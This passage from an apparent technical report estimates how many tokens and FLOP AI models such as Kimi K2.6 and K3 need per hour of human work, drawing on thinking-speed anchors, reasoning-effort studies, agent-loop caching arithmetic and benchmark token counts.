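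The 9,600 in that row is just the typist's speed again. Zheng and Meister multiplied 120 words a minute by the information in each English word to get 10 bits a second, so dividing by the same figure returns 120 words a minute. The blindfolded champion's 11.8 bits a second is a partial check, because it converts to 11,300 tokens an hour without relying on typing speed. But the champion is memorising the positions of coloured stickers, and there is no particular reason to convert that into tokens of English prose.

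The larger problem is that the bit rate covers only the differences that change the outcome of a task, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard. It also misses most of the deliberation behind a choice. An engineer may consider ten explanations for a fault, reject nine and fix it by changing a single character. The fix carries a few bits however long the engineer thought, whereas a model that worked through the same ten explanations in writing would have generated tokens for all of them.

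Zheng and Meister doubt that a much faster stream of thought exists behind the behaviour. In their view, people feel as if they could have a thousand thoughts at once because they could have any one of about a thousand in the next second. They point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Jiang is more cautious because the measurements come from behaviour and can't exclude a faster internal stream, whose size Jiang leaves as a question for experiments. This caution matters a good deal for a token estimate, which would have to include all twenty lines of play that a grandmaster considers, one after another, before making a single move.

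### Thought that isn't in words

All the anchors in words per minute treat thought as something like text, but roughly three quarters of the moments sampled in the beeper studies contain no inner speaking. Some people report an almost constant inner voice and others report none, though Fernyhough warns that current methods probably can't establish that a given person never uses inner speech.

People who report little inner speech can evidently still think, which suggests that the speed of the inner voice doesn't set the speed of thought. If it did, these people should struggle with nearly everything. Psychologists compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging rhymes, but the two groups did about equally well at switching between tasks.

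Much skilled work is visual or physical. An architect can picture a staircase turned around, and a mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to strip. In Jiang's example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube, the solver makes a single simple decision, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Nobody knows how many words are equivalent to such a decision, let alone to the movements that carry it out.

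An anchor can either leave out wordless thought or assign a word rate to all of a person's time. Leaving it out gives something like the 4,800 tokens an hour from the beeper studies and counts an architect's half-hour of silent visualising as no work. Epoch takes the second approach, applying 380 words a minute to every minute of an eight-hour day. This seems closer to what the estimate needs, because the architect's employer pays for the visualising too, but it requires a conversion rate between mental images and words, which nobody has measured.

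### Human tokens and model tokens

Even a perfect measurement of human thought wouldn't settle the number of tokens a model needs. The simplest case assumes one model token for each human token, and that is easier to examine as a factor in the formula:

**tokens per human-hour = human tokens per hour × model tokens per human token**

Epoch AI doubts that the last factor is always 1 and gives the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

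Suppose a translator spends an hour on a 400-word English passage. At Epoch's rate, that hour contains about 30,000 tokens of thought. A model that translates the passage directly reads about 530 tokens and writes a similar number, for a total of roughly 1,070, or 28 times fewer. By the 2N rule, K2.6 would use 6.8e13 FLOP to process those tokens, compared with 1.9e15 for 30,000. The translator spends most of the hour searching for words, trying out phrasings and revising, while the model does the equivalent in the layers of its forward passes without generating extra tokens.

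On software tasks that take people about an hour, however, Epoch estimates that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 3 to 33 for each human token. The ratio varies almost a thousandfold between the translation example and the top of that range. The published anchors for human thinking speed, from typing to Davidson's figure, vary by less than a factor of nine, so the assumption about the ratio matters far more than the choice between 238 and 380 words a minute.

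Guo explains the high counts in a blog post by arguing that a language model can carry information forward only by generating tokens, while a person recognises a friend's face or sees a good chess move without words. This goes too far, as translation shows. A model does a lot of computation on each token before it writes the next one, and it keeps the intermediate results for later tokens to use. But it has a fixed number of layers, 61 in K2.6, so a problem that needs a long chain of dependent steps won't fit into one forward pass. The model then has to write out some of the steps, including some that a person would take silently or skip.

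A person also already knows things about a task that a model has to read. Jiang notes that a few spoken words can convey a lot because speaker and listener share a history and a situation. An employee of ten years may need only the message "same problem as last spring", while a model may also need to read last spring's correspondence. That adds input tokens that no measure of human thinking speed includes.

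McNamara and Marpu point out that the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits it into tokens. In their example, the four words "AI is transforming jobs" become five tokens. At that ratio, 380 words a minute is 28,500 tokens an hour instead of 30,400, a trivial change. Other languages can make a larger difference, because many tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces than English. At 2.5 tokens a word, the same speed would be 57,000 tokens an hour. Words also vary in how much they convey, since a single Finnish or Turkish word can express what takes several in English.

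These differences affect the model's compute, since it runs a forward pass for every extra token, but they don't reflect differences between people. The study of 17 languages that Zheng and Meister cite found that people convey information at about the same rate in all of them, so there is little reason to count an hour of a Finn's thinking as more than an hour of an American's because a tokenizer splits Finnish into more tokens.

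The best reason to use a thinking-speed anchor despite these weaknesses is that it gives a rough starting point when nothing better is available. Task data exist only for models that someone has tested on work with known human times, whereas anyone can apply an anchor to a new model, or to one that doesn't exist yet. The figure of 12,000 tokens an hour is within a factor of about three of both the typing figure and Davidson's. That difference is tolerable in a calculation where the number of active parameters in a closed model may be uncertain by a factor of six. Epoch calls its calculation speculative and gives thinking speed only part of the weight, combining it with token counts from finished tasks.

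That defence works only for a first guess at the order of magnitude, and even that guess can be badly off for some kinds of work, such as translation. A thinking-speed anchor can't be used to compare models because it ignores how many tokens each one needs for a task. If a new model fixes the same bug with half the tokens of the old one, and each token takes as many operations as before, the computation per human-hour halves, but the anchor would still give 30,000 tokens for both.

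## Adding reasoning tokens and agent loops

An estimate for a specific model and settings has to include hidden reasoning tokens, extra attempts, and the text that an agent loop resends to the model on every turn. Reasoning tokens and extra attempts add their full computation. Resent text adds much less, although it makes up more than 90% of the tokens in many usage records.

### Hidden reasoning and effort settings

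Companies often hide a model's reasoning tokens from the user, but each one takes a full forward pass, just as an answer token does. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 runs of various models on seven benchmarks. In the median run with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the inference cost. Since reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, the model generated at least 18 reasoning tokens for each answer token. Most of these benchmarks consist of exam questions with short answers. The share was lower when the answer was long, so 18 to 1 is probably too high for work such as drafting a report.

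Many models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Wani and colleagues report the change in accuracy from one setting to a higher one, and the change in accuracy per multiple of tokens. Dividing the first by the second gives how many times more tokens the model generated at the higher setting.

| Model | Change in effort | Benchmark | Tokens generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
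| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra-high | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | × 5.9 | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra-high | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | × 2.3 | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra-high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | × 3.3 | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | High to extra-high | GPQA Diamond (science) | × 1.7 | +0.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to maximum | GPQA Diamond (science) | × 2.7 | −1.7 points |
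| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | × 1.6 | +2.4 points |

The formula divides tokens by the success rate s. If a user can retry failures and each attempt has the same chance of success, doubling the tokens reduces the computation per success only if it more than doubles s. None of the changes in the table raises s nearly enough to reduce the computation per success. More effort is worth the computation on problems that the model never solves at a lower setting, because retrying at that setting would not help.

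The token counts behind these figures are averages, which a few very long runs can dominate. Wani and colleagues excluded one comparison in which Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 tokens with reasoning off and 48,000 with it on, probably because the model got stuck repeating itself. Excluding it makes sense in a study of whether reasoning helps, but an estimate of computation should include such runs because the chips perform the operations even if the text is useless. For the same reason, the estimate should use the mean number of tokens per task rather than the median.

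### When a larger model needs fewer operations

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters according to NVIDIA (2026). By the 2N rule it needs 2.1e11 FLOP per token, 3.25 times as many as K2.6. Before Moonshot released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, which would imply about half as many FLOP per token. If the two models are equally likely to succeed and the prompt is short, K3 uses less computation whenever K2.6 needs more than 3.25 times as many tokens.

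That can easily happen. Wani and colleagues cite the OckBench benchmark, on which smaller reasoning models wrote disproportionately long chains of reasoning to make up for their lower capacity. Some of the effort changes in the table also more than triple the number of tokens.

A long prompt favours the smaller model, because the larger one has to spend 3.25 times as much on reading it, however briefly it reasons. If both models read P fresh tokens and K3 then generates R tokens, K2.6 breaks even when it generates

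**3.25 × R + 2.25 × P**

With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens from K3, that comes to 17,750 tokens, nearly nine times K3's output. So a larger model with less reasoning is most likely to save operations on short questions that need a lot of reasoning, and least likely to save them on long documents that need a brief answer.

The compute used for attention moves the break-even point in K3's favour, because K3 would have fewer earlier tokens to attend to and most of its layers don't attend to each one separately. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in K3's published configuration, and only 24 of them use full attention. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, so their work per token doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

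### Repeated attempts and several agents

A model can also attempt a task several times, and a person or program then picks the best result. When the task is a single question, the attempts share a prompt, which the server processes only once. The earlier request, with 20,000 cached tokens, 5,000 fresh ones and 1,000 tokens of output, takes 8.8e14 FLOP on K2.6, of which 6.0e14 are used to process the input and 2.8e14 to generate the output. Eight answers would take 2.8e15 FLOP, a little over three times as much as one. In an agent loop, the attempts diverge after the first few steps, so eight attempts take nearly eight times the computation of one.

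If the model makes a fixed number of attempts, the token counts in the formula must include all of them, and s becomes the chance that the final choice is correct. Dividing by the success rate of a single attempt as well would count the failures twice. Suppose K2.6 always makes four attempts at each bug, and each attempt has an 80.2% chance of fixing it. If the attempts are independent and tests identify a working fix, K2.6 succeeds 99.8% of the time and uses about four attempts' worth of computation per success. Making one attempt at a time and stopping at the first success would take about 1.25 attempts on average. Running all four in parallel is faster but uses about three times as much computation.

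Agents can also divide a task among themselves. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on building whole programs, either alone or with the option of delegating parts to up to 20 subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, allowing subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The gain was also smaller than the chance variation between two runs of the same set-up on the same task, which differed by about 7 points on average.

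Subagents helped more on hard tasks, where they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and raised the cost by 275%. But Lyu and colleagues got most of that gain from a single agent by adding one sentence to its prompt, which told it to study the program's behaviour before starting to copy it. This added 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer, subagents added only 2.8 points on the same hard tasks.

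These multiples are in dollars at list prices, so they track FLOP only loosely. Still, multiplying by the number of agents would overestimate the compute. The main agent typically started seven to ten subagents, but the cost only about tripled because each subagent did part of the job.

The same was true of a search in theoretical physics, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026). Groups of 5 agents used 173 to 271 million tokens, groups of 18 used 423 to 458 million, and groups of 48 used 936 to 979 million. The largest groups had 9.6 times as many agents as the smallest but used only 3.5 to 5.7 times as many tokens, although the paper calls token use roughly proportional to the number of agents. The largest groups also got better final results, and got them sooner, but they did not get better results per token. When the groups of 18 and 48 had used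 as many tokens as two agents working separately, their results were worse than those of the two agents.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that need several linked steps, when both systems have the same limit on thinking tokens. Using several agents mainly helps to finish sooner or to keep improving a result after one agent has stopped. It rarely reduces the compute needed for an hour's work, and the number of agents is a poor guide to how much work they do.

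### An agent loop turn by turn

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. On each turn it reads 1,000 tokens of output from its last command, then generates 500 tokens of reasoning and a new command. The software sends the whole conversation with every request.

| Turn | New tokens | Resent tokens | Processed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
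| 10 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 82,500 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 73,500 | 1,912,500 |

For a loop of T turns that each add k tokens, the total is k + 2k + 3k and so on up to Tk, which gives

**tokens processed = k × T(T + 1) / 2**

After 50 turns the total is 1.9 million tokens, but only 75,000 of them are distinct. The ratio of total to distinct tokens after T turns is (T + 1)/2, here 25.5, regardless of turn length. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) used the same formula to estimate how much of its agents' input had been cached, because its logs recorded only totals.

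Real loops usually resend more tokens than the formula predicts, because they start with a long block of instructions and files. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes coding sessions that averaged 13 turns, for which the formula gives 7 tokens processed per distinct token. The sessions actually processed about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new, a ratio of 14.

An agent that takes fewer turns resends fewer tokens, even if it reads the same material. If the agent in the example ran two commands on each turn, it would finish in 25 turns of 3,000 tokens and process 975,000 tokens instead of 1.9 million. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use several tools, identifies weak parallel tool calling as an important source of token inefficiency. But its figures count all the input and output of every request, including resent tokens. The agent in the example would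 still read and write the same 75,000 distinct tokens, so if the server caches them, running two commands per turn would save very little computation.

The length of each turn also depends on whether the software keeps the reasoning. If 400 of the 500 generated tokens are reasoning and the software removes them afterwards, each turn adds only 1,100 tokens and the conversation ends at 55,000. Removing them requires a little extra computation, because the server must process the visible part of the turn again now that it follows different text. Kimi K3 doesn't allow this removal, and NVIDIA tells developers to send back its complete messages, including the reasoning. Wani and colleagues warn that retained reasoning can crowd out instructions and tool results later in the task.

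### What caching saves

Caching lets the server skip both the weight computation for the resent tokens and the computation of their attention to earlier text. But on turn 50, each of the 1,500 new tokens still attends to more than 73,500 others.

For the whole 50-turn loop, K2.6 needs the following:

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.2e17 FLOP | 4.8e15 FLOP |
| Attention | 1.3e17 FLOP | 1.3e16 FLOP |
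| Total | 2.5e17 FLOP | 1.8e16 FLOP |

Caching divides the weight computation by 25.5 but the attention computation by only 10, so the total falls by a factor of 14. Multiplying all 1.9 million tokens by 2N gives 1.2e17 FLOP, about seven times the true figure with caching. Multiplying only the 75,000 distinct tokens by 2N gives 4.8e15 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 3.6. The second method is the better starting point, but for a conversation this long the estimate must also include the attention term.

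Prices are a worse guide to the saving from caching. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, and that keeping a token in the cache for an hour costs twice the fresh price. At those prices, caching cuts the input bill for a 50-turn loop by a factor of only 4.6, and it costs more than it saves in loops of five turns or fewer. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that caching cut the bill by about 61% and left the agents' behaviour unchanged, so an estimate needs no adjustment to the success rate or the length of the answers.

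### Cache misses and summaries

Servers keep stored keys and values for a limited time, sometimes as little as five minutes. If an agent waits longer than that for a slow test or an absent user, the next request misses the cache and the server has to process the whole conversation again. On the last turn of the example, a miss means reprocessing 73,500 old tokens, which takes 1.1e16 FLOP and would add nearly two thirds to the computation for the entire run. A miss halfway through, with 36,000 tokens of history, would add 3.9e15 FLOP.

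Long conversations also force agents to cut their history. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Sessions that needed a cut accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served, and the median cut removed 72.8% of the conversation.

Shortening the conversation history reduces the computation needed for later turns, but the shortening itself takes computation. The stored keys and values for a token depend on all the text before it, so if the software changes something early in the conversation, the server has to recompute them for all the text after that point.

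Suppose the agent in the example continues past turn 50 and cuts its 75,000-token history by the Copilot median, to 20,400 tokens. K2.6 uses 1.8e15 FLOP to process the shortened history, and another 1.4e15 if the agent first writes a 2,000-token summary with the full history still in context. Each later turn then takes about 3.7e14 fewer FLOP, because new tokens have less to attend to. After about nine turns, the total saving exceeds the compute used for the summary and reprocessing. An agent about to finish would use less compute by keeping its full history, provided it still fits in the context window.

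Satish and colleagues tested 65 ways of shortening an agent's conversation history, using three open models and nearly 35,000 runs. With a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, deleting old tool results once the conversation passed a set length reduced the tokens to 57% of the original and the cost to 71%. Deleting them after every step saved a similar share of tokens but only reduced the cost to 95%, because the constant changes kept invalidating the cache. The agent solved about as many problems with either method as with its full history.

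Replacing the whole history with a summary did worse. Compared with no summary, it reduced the tokens to 59% and the bill to 93%, but the success rate fell from 53% to 42%, so each solved problem cost roughly 17% more. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, nearly every method lowered the Qwen model's success rate, by 5 to 13 points. These were small models with fairly short histories, and a model whose context window is full has to cut something. Still, a lower token total after summarising doesn't necessarily mean a lower FLOP count.

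### What 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 used

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) has the most useful breakdown of an agent's tokens for the running example, because it tests K3, which comes from the same company as K2.6 and has a known size. Smékal chose five bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and wrote twelve descriptions of each. He ran K3 on each description 15 times at each of three effort levels (low, high and maximum), for a total of 5 × 12 × 3 × 15 = 2,700 runs.

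The average run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum, 4.8 times as much. These are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very expensive runs. The ratio ranged from 3.6 on one bug to 6.5 on another. The extra effort improved results little, because K3 solved four of the five bugs in at least 98% of runs across all settings. Harder bugs would have left more room for improvement.

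The cost breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much the computation rose. K3's list prices per million tokens are $3.00 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output.

| | Low effort | Maximum effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.117 | $0.561 | × 4.8 |
| All tokens processed | 116,000 | 750,000 | × 6.4 |
| New tokens (fresh input and output) | 12,000 | 42,000 | × 3.5 |
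| FLOP by the 2N rule | 2.5e15 | 8.7e15 | × 3.5 |

Only the cost row comes directly from Smékal. The other rows combine that cost with the average mix of tokens at each setting, so they are approximate. Using total tokens instead would make the increase in computation look nearly twice as large, because most of the extra tokens at maximum effort were earlier text that K3 received again on additional turns.

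The task description also affected the cost. The full versions had sections for requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behaviour, and were 560 to 940 tokens long. Cutting them down to a short account of what a user needs, at 109 to 149 tokens, raised the cost by an average of 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. The cost rose by 13% to 24% on four bugs and by 115% on the fifth. With only five bugs the average is uncertain, and Smékal's 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%. The success rate didn't measurably change.

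The loop formula helps explain why cost rose faster than the number of turns. With 16% more turns of the same length, an agent reads and writes 16% more new text but processes about 35% more text in total, and both increases raise the cost.

Leaving the examples of correct behaviour out of the description increased the number of turns by 20.1% at low effort but only 2.1% at maximum effort, where K3 reasoned at length either way. When Smékal told K3 exactly which lines to change, the cost fell to between 5% and 19% of the cost with the full description, so most of the cost came from working out what to do. This complicates estimates of tokens per human-hour, because a person also takes longer with a vague description. The model's tokens and the person's time are comparable only if both work from the same description.

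Repeated runs with the same description and effort setting typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.34 in either direction, and no description made them more consistent. A single trial run, which cost 11 cents, predicted what the same bug would cost under other descriptions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. For estimating tokens per human-hour on a new kind of task, one measurement seems more useful than careful extrapolation from other tasks.

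### Converting the token shares into FLOP

Across all the runs, 93.7% of the tokens that K3 processed were cached input, 3.6% were fresh input and 2.7% were output. The split between cached and fresh input comes from applying Smékal's cache hit rate of 96.3% to input tokens, which were 97.3% of the total. The hit rate must refer to input only. If it were a share of all tokens, fresh input would be 1.0% of tokens and about 4% of the cost, but Smékal puts its share of the cost at 13.4%.

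Per million tokens processed, then, K3 ran forward passes for only 63,000.

| FLOP per million tokens processed | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| K3, weights only | 2.1e17 | 1.3e16 |
| K2.6, weights only | 6.4e16 | 4.0e15 |
| K2.6, with attention at 25,000 tokens of context | 1.0e17 | 1.2e16 |

The weight computation differs by a factor of 16. Adding attention for K2.6 reduces the gap to a factor of about eight. The context of 25,000 tokens is reasonable because Smékal's costs and turn counts imply requests of roughly 12,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the bug. The K2.6 rows assume that K2.6 would produce the same mix of tokens as K3, which nobody has checked.

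### Which tokens to multiply by 2N

The rule is to multiply a token by 2N each time the model runs a forward pass for it, and not when the server merely reuses its stored keys and values. Applied to the categories in a typical usage record, the rule works out as follows:

| Tokens | Multiply by 2N? |
|---|---|
| Output, including hidden reasoning | Yes |
| Fresh input | Yes |
| Cache writes (input that the server processes and then stores) | Yes |
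| Old text processed again after a cache miss or a summary | Yes, each time |
| Cache reads | No, but they count towards the context length in the attention term |

Tokens from subagents and discarded attempts follow the same rule. Cache writes are easy to confuse with cache reads, but they need a forward pass. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that Anthropic lists and prices the two separately. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 141 subagents worked on machine-checked proofs of competition problems. Of the 1.9 billion tokens used, 95.4% were cache reads, 3.8% cache writes and 0.9% output. Excluding cache writes along with cache reads would have removed more than four fifths of the tokens that needed a forward pass.

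Some records give only a total token count. For a long agent run with a working cache, dividing the total by 15 or 20 gives a fair estimate of the new tokens. The ratio of total to new tokens was 16 in Smékal's runs, 21 in the Putnam run and 14 in the sessions from *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*. A record of one million tokens would contain 50,000 to 67,000 new ones, or 3.2e15 to 4.3e15 FLOP for K2.6 before attention. A single question and answer has little or no resent text, so the compute estimate is 2N times the whole total.

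## Measuring tokens per hour of work from finished tasks

The task anchor uses token counts from finished tasks instead of guesses about human thought. A researcher finds out how long people need for a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and divides the tokens the model used by the hours the people took. If a programmer takes 40 minutes to fix a bug and a model processes 120,000 new tokens to fix it, the result is 180,000 tokens per human-hour. That is six times the 30,000 that Epoch AI estimated from the speed of human thought.

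With several tasks, the method of averaging matters. Suppose the model also needs 240,000 tokens for a task that takes a person four hours, or 60,000 per human-hour. The average of the two rates is 120,000, but dividing total tokens by total hours gives 77,000. The second figure is the right one for a day's work, because the long task fills more of the day.

### Timing people on software tasks

Most task-based estimates rely on METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task and summarises the results as a time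 horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts doing their usual work, because its contractors start each task with little context. Suppose a model uses 300,000 tokens on one of METR's one-hour tasks. If an employee who knows the code needs only 20 minutes for that task, the model uses 900,000 tokens per hour of that employee's work. The anchor therefore fits a new hire or a freelancer better than an experienced employee.

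Two features of the human times have the opposite effect. METR leaves out the hours of people who tried a task and failed, and it averages the remaining times with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average whenever the times differ. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half.

Epoch AI used METR's tasks to get the range mentioned earlier, 100,000 to 1 million GPT-5 tokens per hour of human work. It doesn't state whether this range includes input tokens, but it treats all the tokens as output. It prices them at GPT-5's output rate, and it uses the range to convert the number of tokens GPT-5 generates in a day into a number of workers.

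METR's own counts almost certainly include input tokens. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, METR mentions that its software used more tokens per action because the model's interface had no setting for requesting several replies to one prompt. The replies would have been about as long either way, so the extra tokens must have come from sending the conversation again for each reply.

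The share of input tokens is less clear, because METR's published data include only a single token count for each run. A later reanalysis assumed that half the tokens were output, which gave roughly the right cost for a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded. For an ordinary coding agent's log, where about 3% of the tokens are output and most of the rest are cached, the same assumption would overstate the cost of GPT-5 more than tenfold. So METR's runs seem to contain an unusually large share of output.

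The software may explain this. METR ran GPT-5 in a program called Triframe, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the best-rated action, so the model generates a lot of text for each step.

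For Kimi K2.6, the estimate depends heavily on how many of the tokens are new. If all 100,000 to 1 million are new, the 2N rule gives 6.4e15 to 6.4e16 FLOP per human-hour. If only one token in 15 or 20 is new, as in the agent logs in the previous section, the range falls to between 3.2e14 and 4.3e15. The better guess on present evidence is an even split between input and output, which would put the result within a factor of two of the higher range.

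In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take humans one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. This cost was calculated at about $5.63 per million tokens, the average of GPT-5's input and output prices, so it corresponds to about 230,000 tokens. Dividing by task length gives 115,000 to 230,000 tokens per human-hour, which is near the bottom of Epoch's range but excludes failed runs.

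### Token budgets are not token counts

METR's later reports give more prominence to token budgets, which limit how many tokens a model may use on one attempt. METR allowed 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It raised the limit to 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although tokens beyond the first 5 million brought only modest gains.

A token budget is only an upper limit on use, so dividing it by a model's time horizon can overstate the tokens needed per hour of work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, this method would give 12 million tokens per human-hour from the full budget, or 1.9 million from the 5 million tokens at which gains tailed off. When METR ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software and raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed, so the method would have quadrupled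 the estimate for the same amount of work.

Ord explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR sets large budgets because it wants to find the best performance a model can reach at any cost. It therefore lets the model continue until its results stop improving. The budget is sometimes just enough for that and sometimes many times more than the model needs.

Even the number of tokens a model actually uses can depend on its budget. METR's software reminds models to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point. These models apparently could have submitted their answers earlier, so their token counts partly reflect the budget METR set.

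### Five hundred bug reports

The largest detailed study of agents' token use is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, by Bai and colleagues. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for 16,000 runs in total. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and three versions of Claude Sonnet. All eight used the same open-source agent software, OpenHands, whereas differences in agent software are one of the main obstacles to comparing models in METR's data.

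The human times are less reliable than METR's because they are expert estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. The experts put each problem in one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Only three problems fell in the top band, so Bai and colleagues merged it with the one below.

Harder problems used more tokens on average, but the link was weak. The rank correlation between difficulty and tokens (Kendall's tau) was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings agree completely. Given two problems from different difficulty bands, the one that experts rated harder used more tokens only about two thirds of the time, or slightly more often depending on how the calculation treats ties. Among problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated over an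 hour, and 11.1% of problems rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes.

A typical problem in the highest band should take a person about ten times as long as one in the lowest, but the bands' token counts overlap, so their averages probably differ by much less than that. The same model would then use far more tokens per human-hour on quick fixes than on long ones, and an estimate from quick fixes would be too high for long jobs. This is probably because a model has to explore an unfamiliar project however small the fix is. In runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, searching and reading the code took 30% of the rounds, nearly as many as fixing the bug.

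Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. When Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

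A twofold spread makes it hard to predict how many tokens a single bug will take, but it matters much less for an average over hundreds of problems, where the high and low runs largely cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove differences between models, though. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on average. If one token in 15 or 20 was new, that is an extra 75,000 to 100,000 new tokens. By the 2N rule, processing them on K2.6 would take 4.8e15 to 6.4e15 FLOP, at least two and a half times the simplest estimate for a whole hour of work.

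The gap between models also appears on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so difficulty doesn't explain it. Kimi-K2, an earlier model in the same series as K2.6, used the most tokens of the eight and had the lowest accuracy. Moonshot has trained new versions since then, so K2.6 may not be as wasteful, but Kimi-K2's result is a good reason not to assume that K2.6 can do an hour's work with as few tokens as GPT-5.

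Differences between tokenizers also affect comparisons between models. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that a developer measured 1.325 times as many tokens for typical Claude Code content with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6. The extra tokens don't mean that the newer model reasons for longer.

A user also can't replace the measurement with the model's own prediction. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect a problem and predict its token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. Two of the older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

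### Token use in an office

Benchmarks consist mostly of software tasks, and no employer pays for the tokens the agents use. SemiAnalysis has published figures from its own office, where the firm pays for the tokens and analysts use agents to turn spreadsheets into dashboards, draw charts, build financial models and analyse company earnings. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compares what the firm spent on tokens for a handful of jobs with what the same human labour would have cost.

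One reader of that comparison estimated that eight hours of analyst work took roughly $7 to $30 of tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. SemiAnalysis puts the average price of that model's tokens at $0.99 per million, so an eight-hour day takes about 7 to 30 million tokens, or 0.9 to 3.8 million per hour of human work.

Most of these tokens are cached input. Nishball and colleagues report about 300 input tokens for every output token in the firm's Claude Code use, and a cache hit rate above 90%. The hit rate can be checked against their prices. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. At a ratio of 300 to 1, the average is $0.99 per million tokens if about 91% of the input is cached. At that rate, 9.4% of all tokens are new (fresh input or output), which gives 80,000 to 350,000 new tokens per human-hour. Only 3,000 to 12,000 of them are output,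 about as much text as a person could type or dictate in an hour.

These examples led an energy forecaster who was estimating how much electricity AI workers might need to cut a central assumption from about 140 million tokens per eight-hour day to around 10 million. The new range extends to about 100 million for harder work. The revision is reasonable, since paid work is closer than a benchmark budget to what the forecast covers. But the estimate fell fourteenfold because of one reader's interpretation of a few examples, which shows how little evidence there was to begin with.

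The examples probably make the agents look better than they are. SemiAnalysis chose them to illustrate how much value it gets from AI, and it estimated how long its staff would have needed. It also says its agents do some work that it couldn't have done before, so there is no human time to compare with for those tasks.

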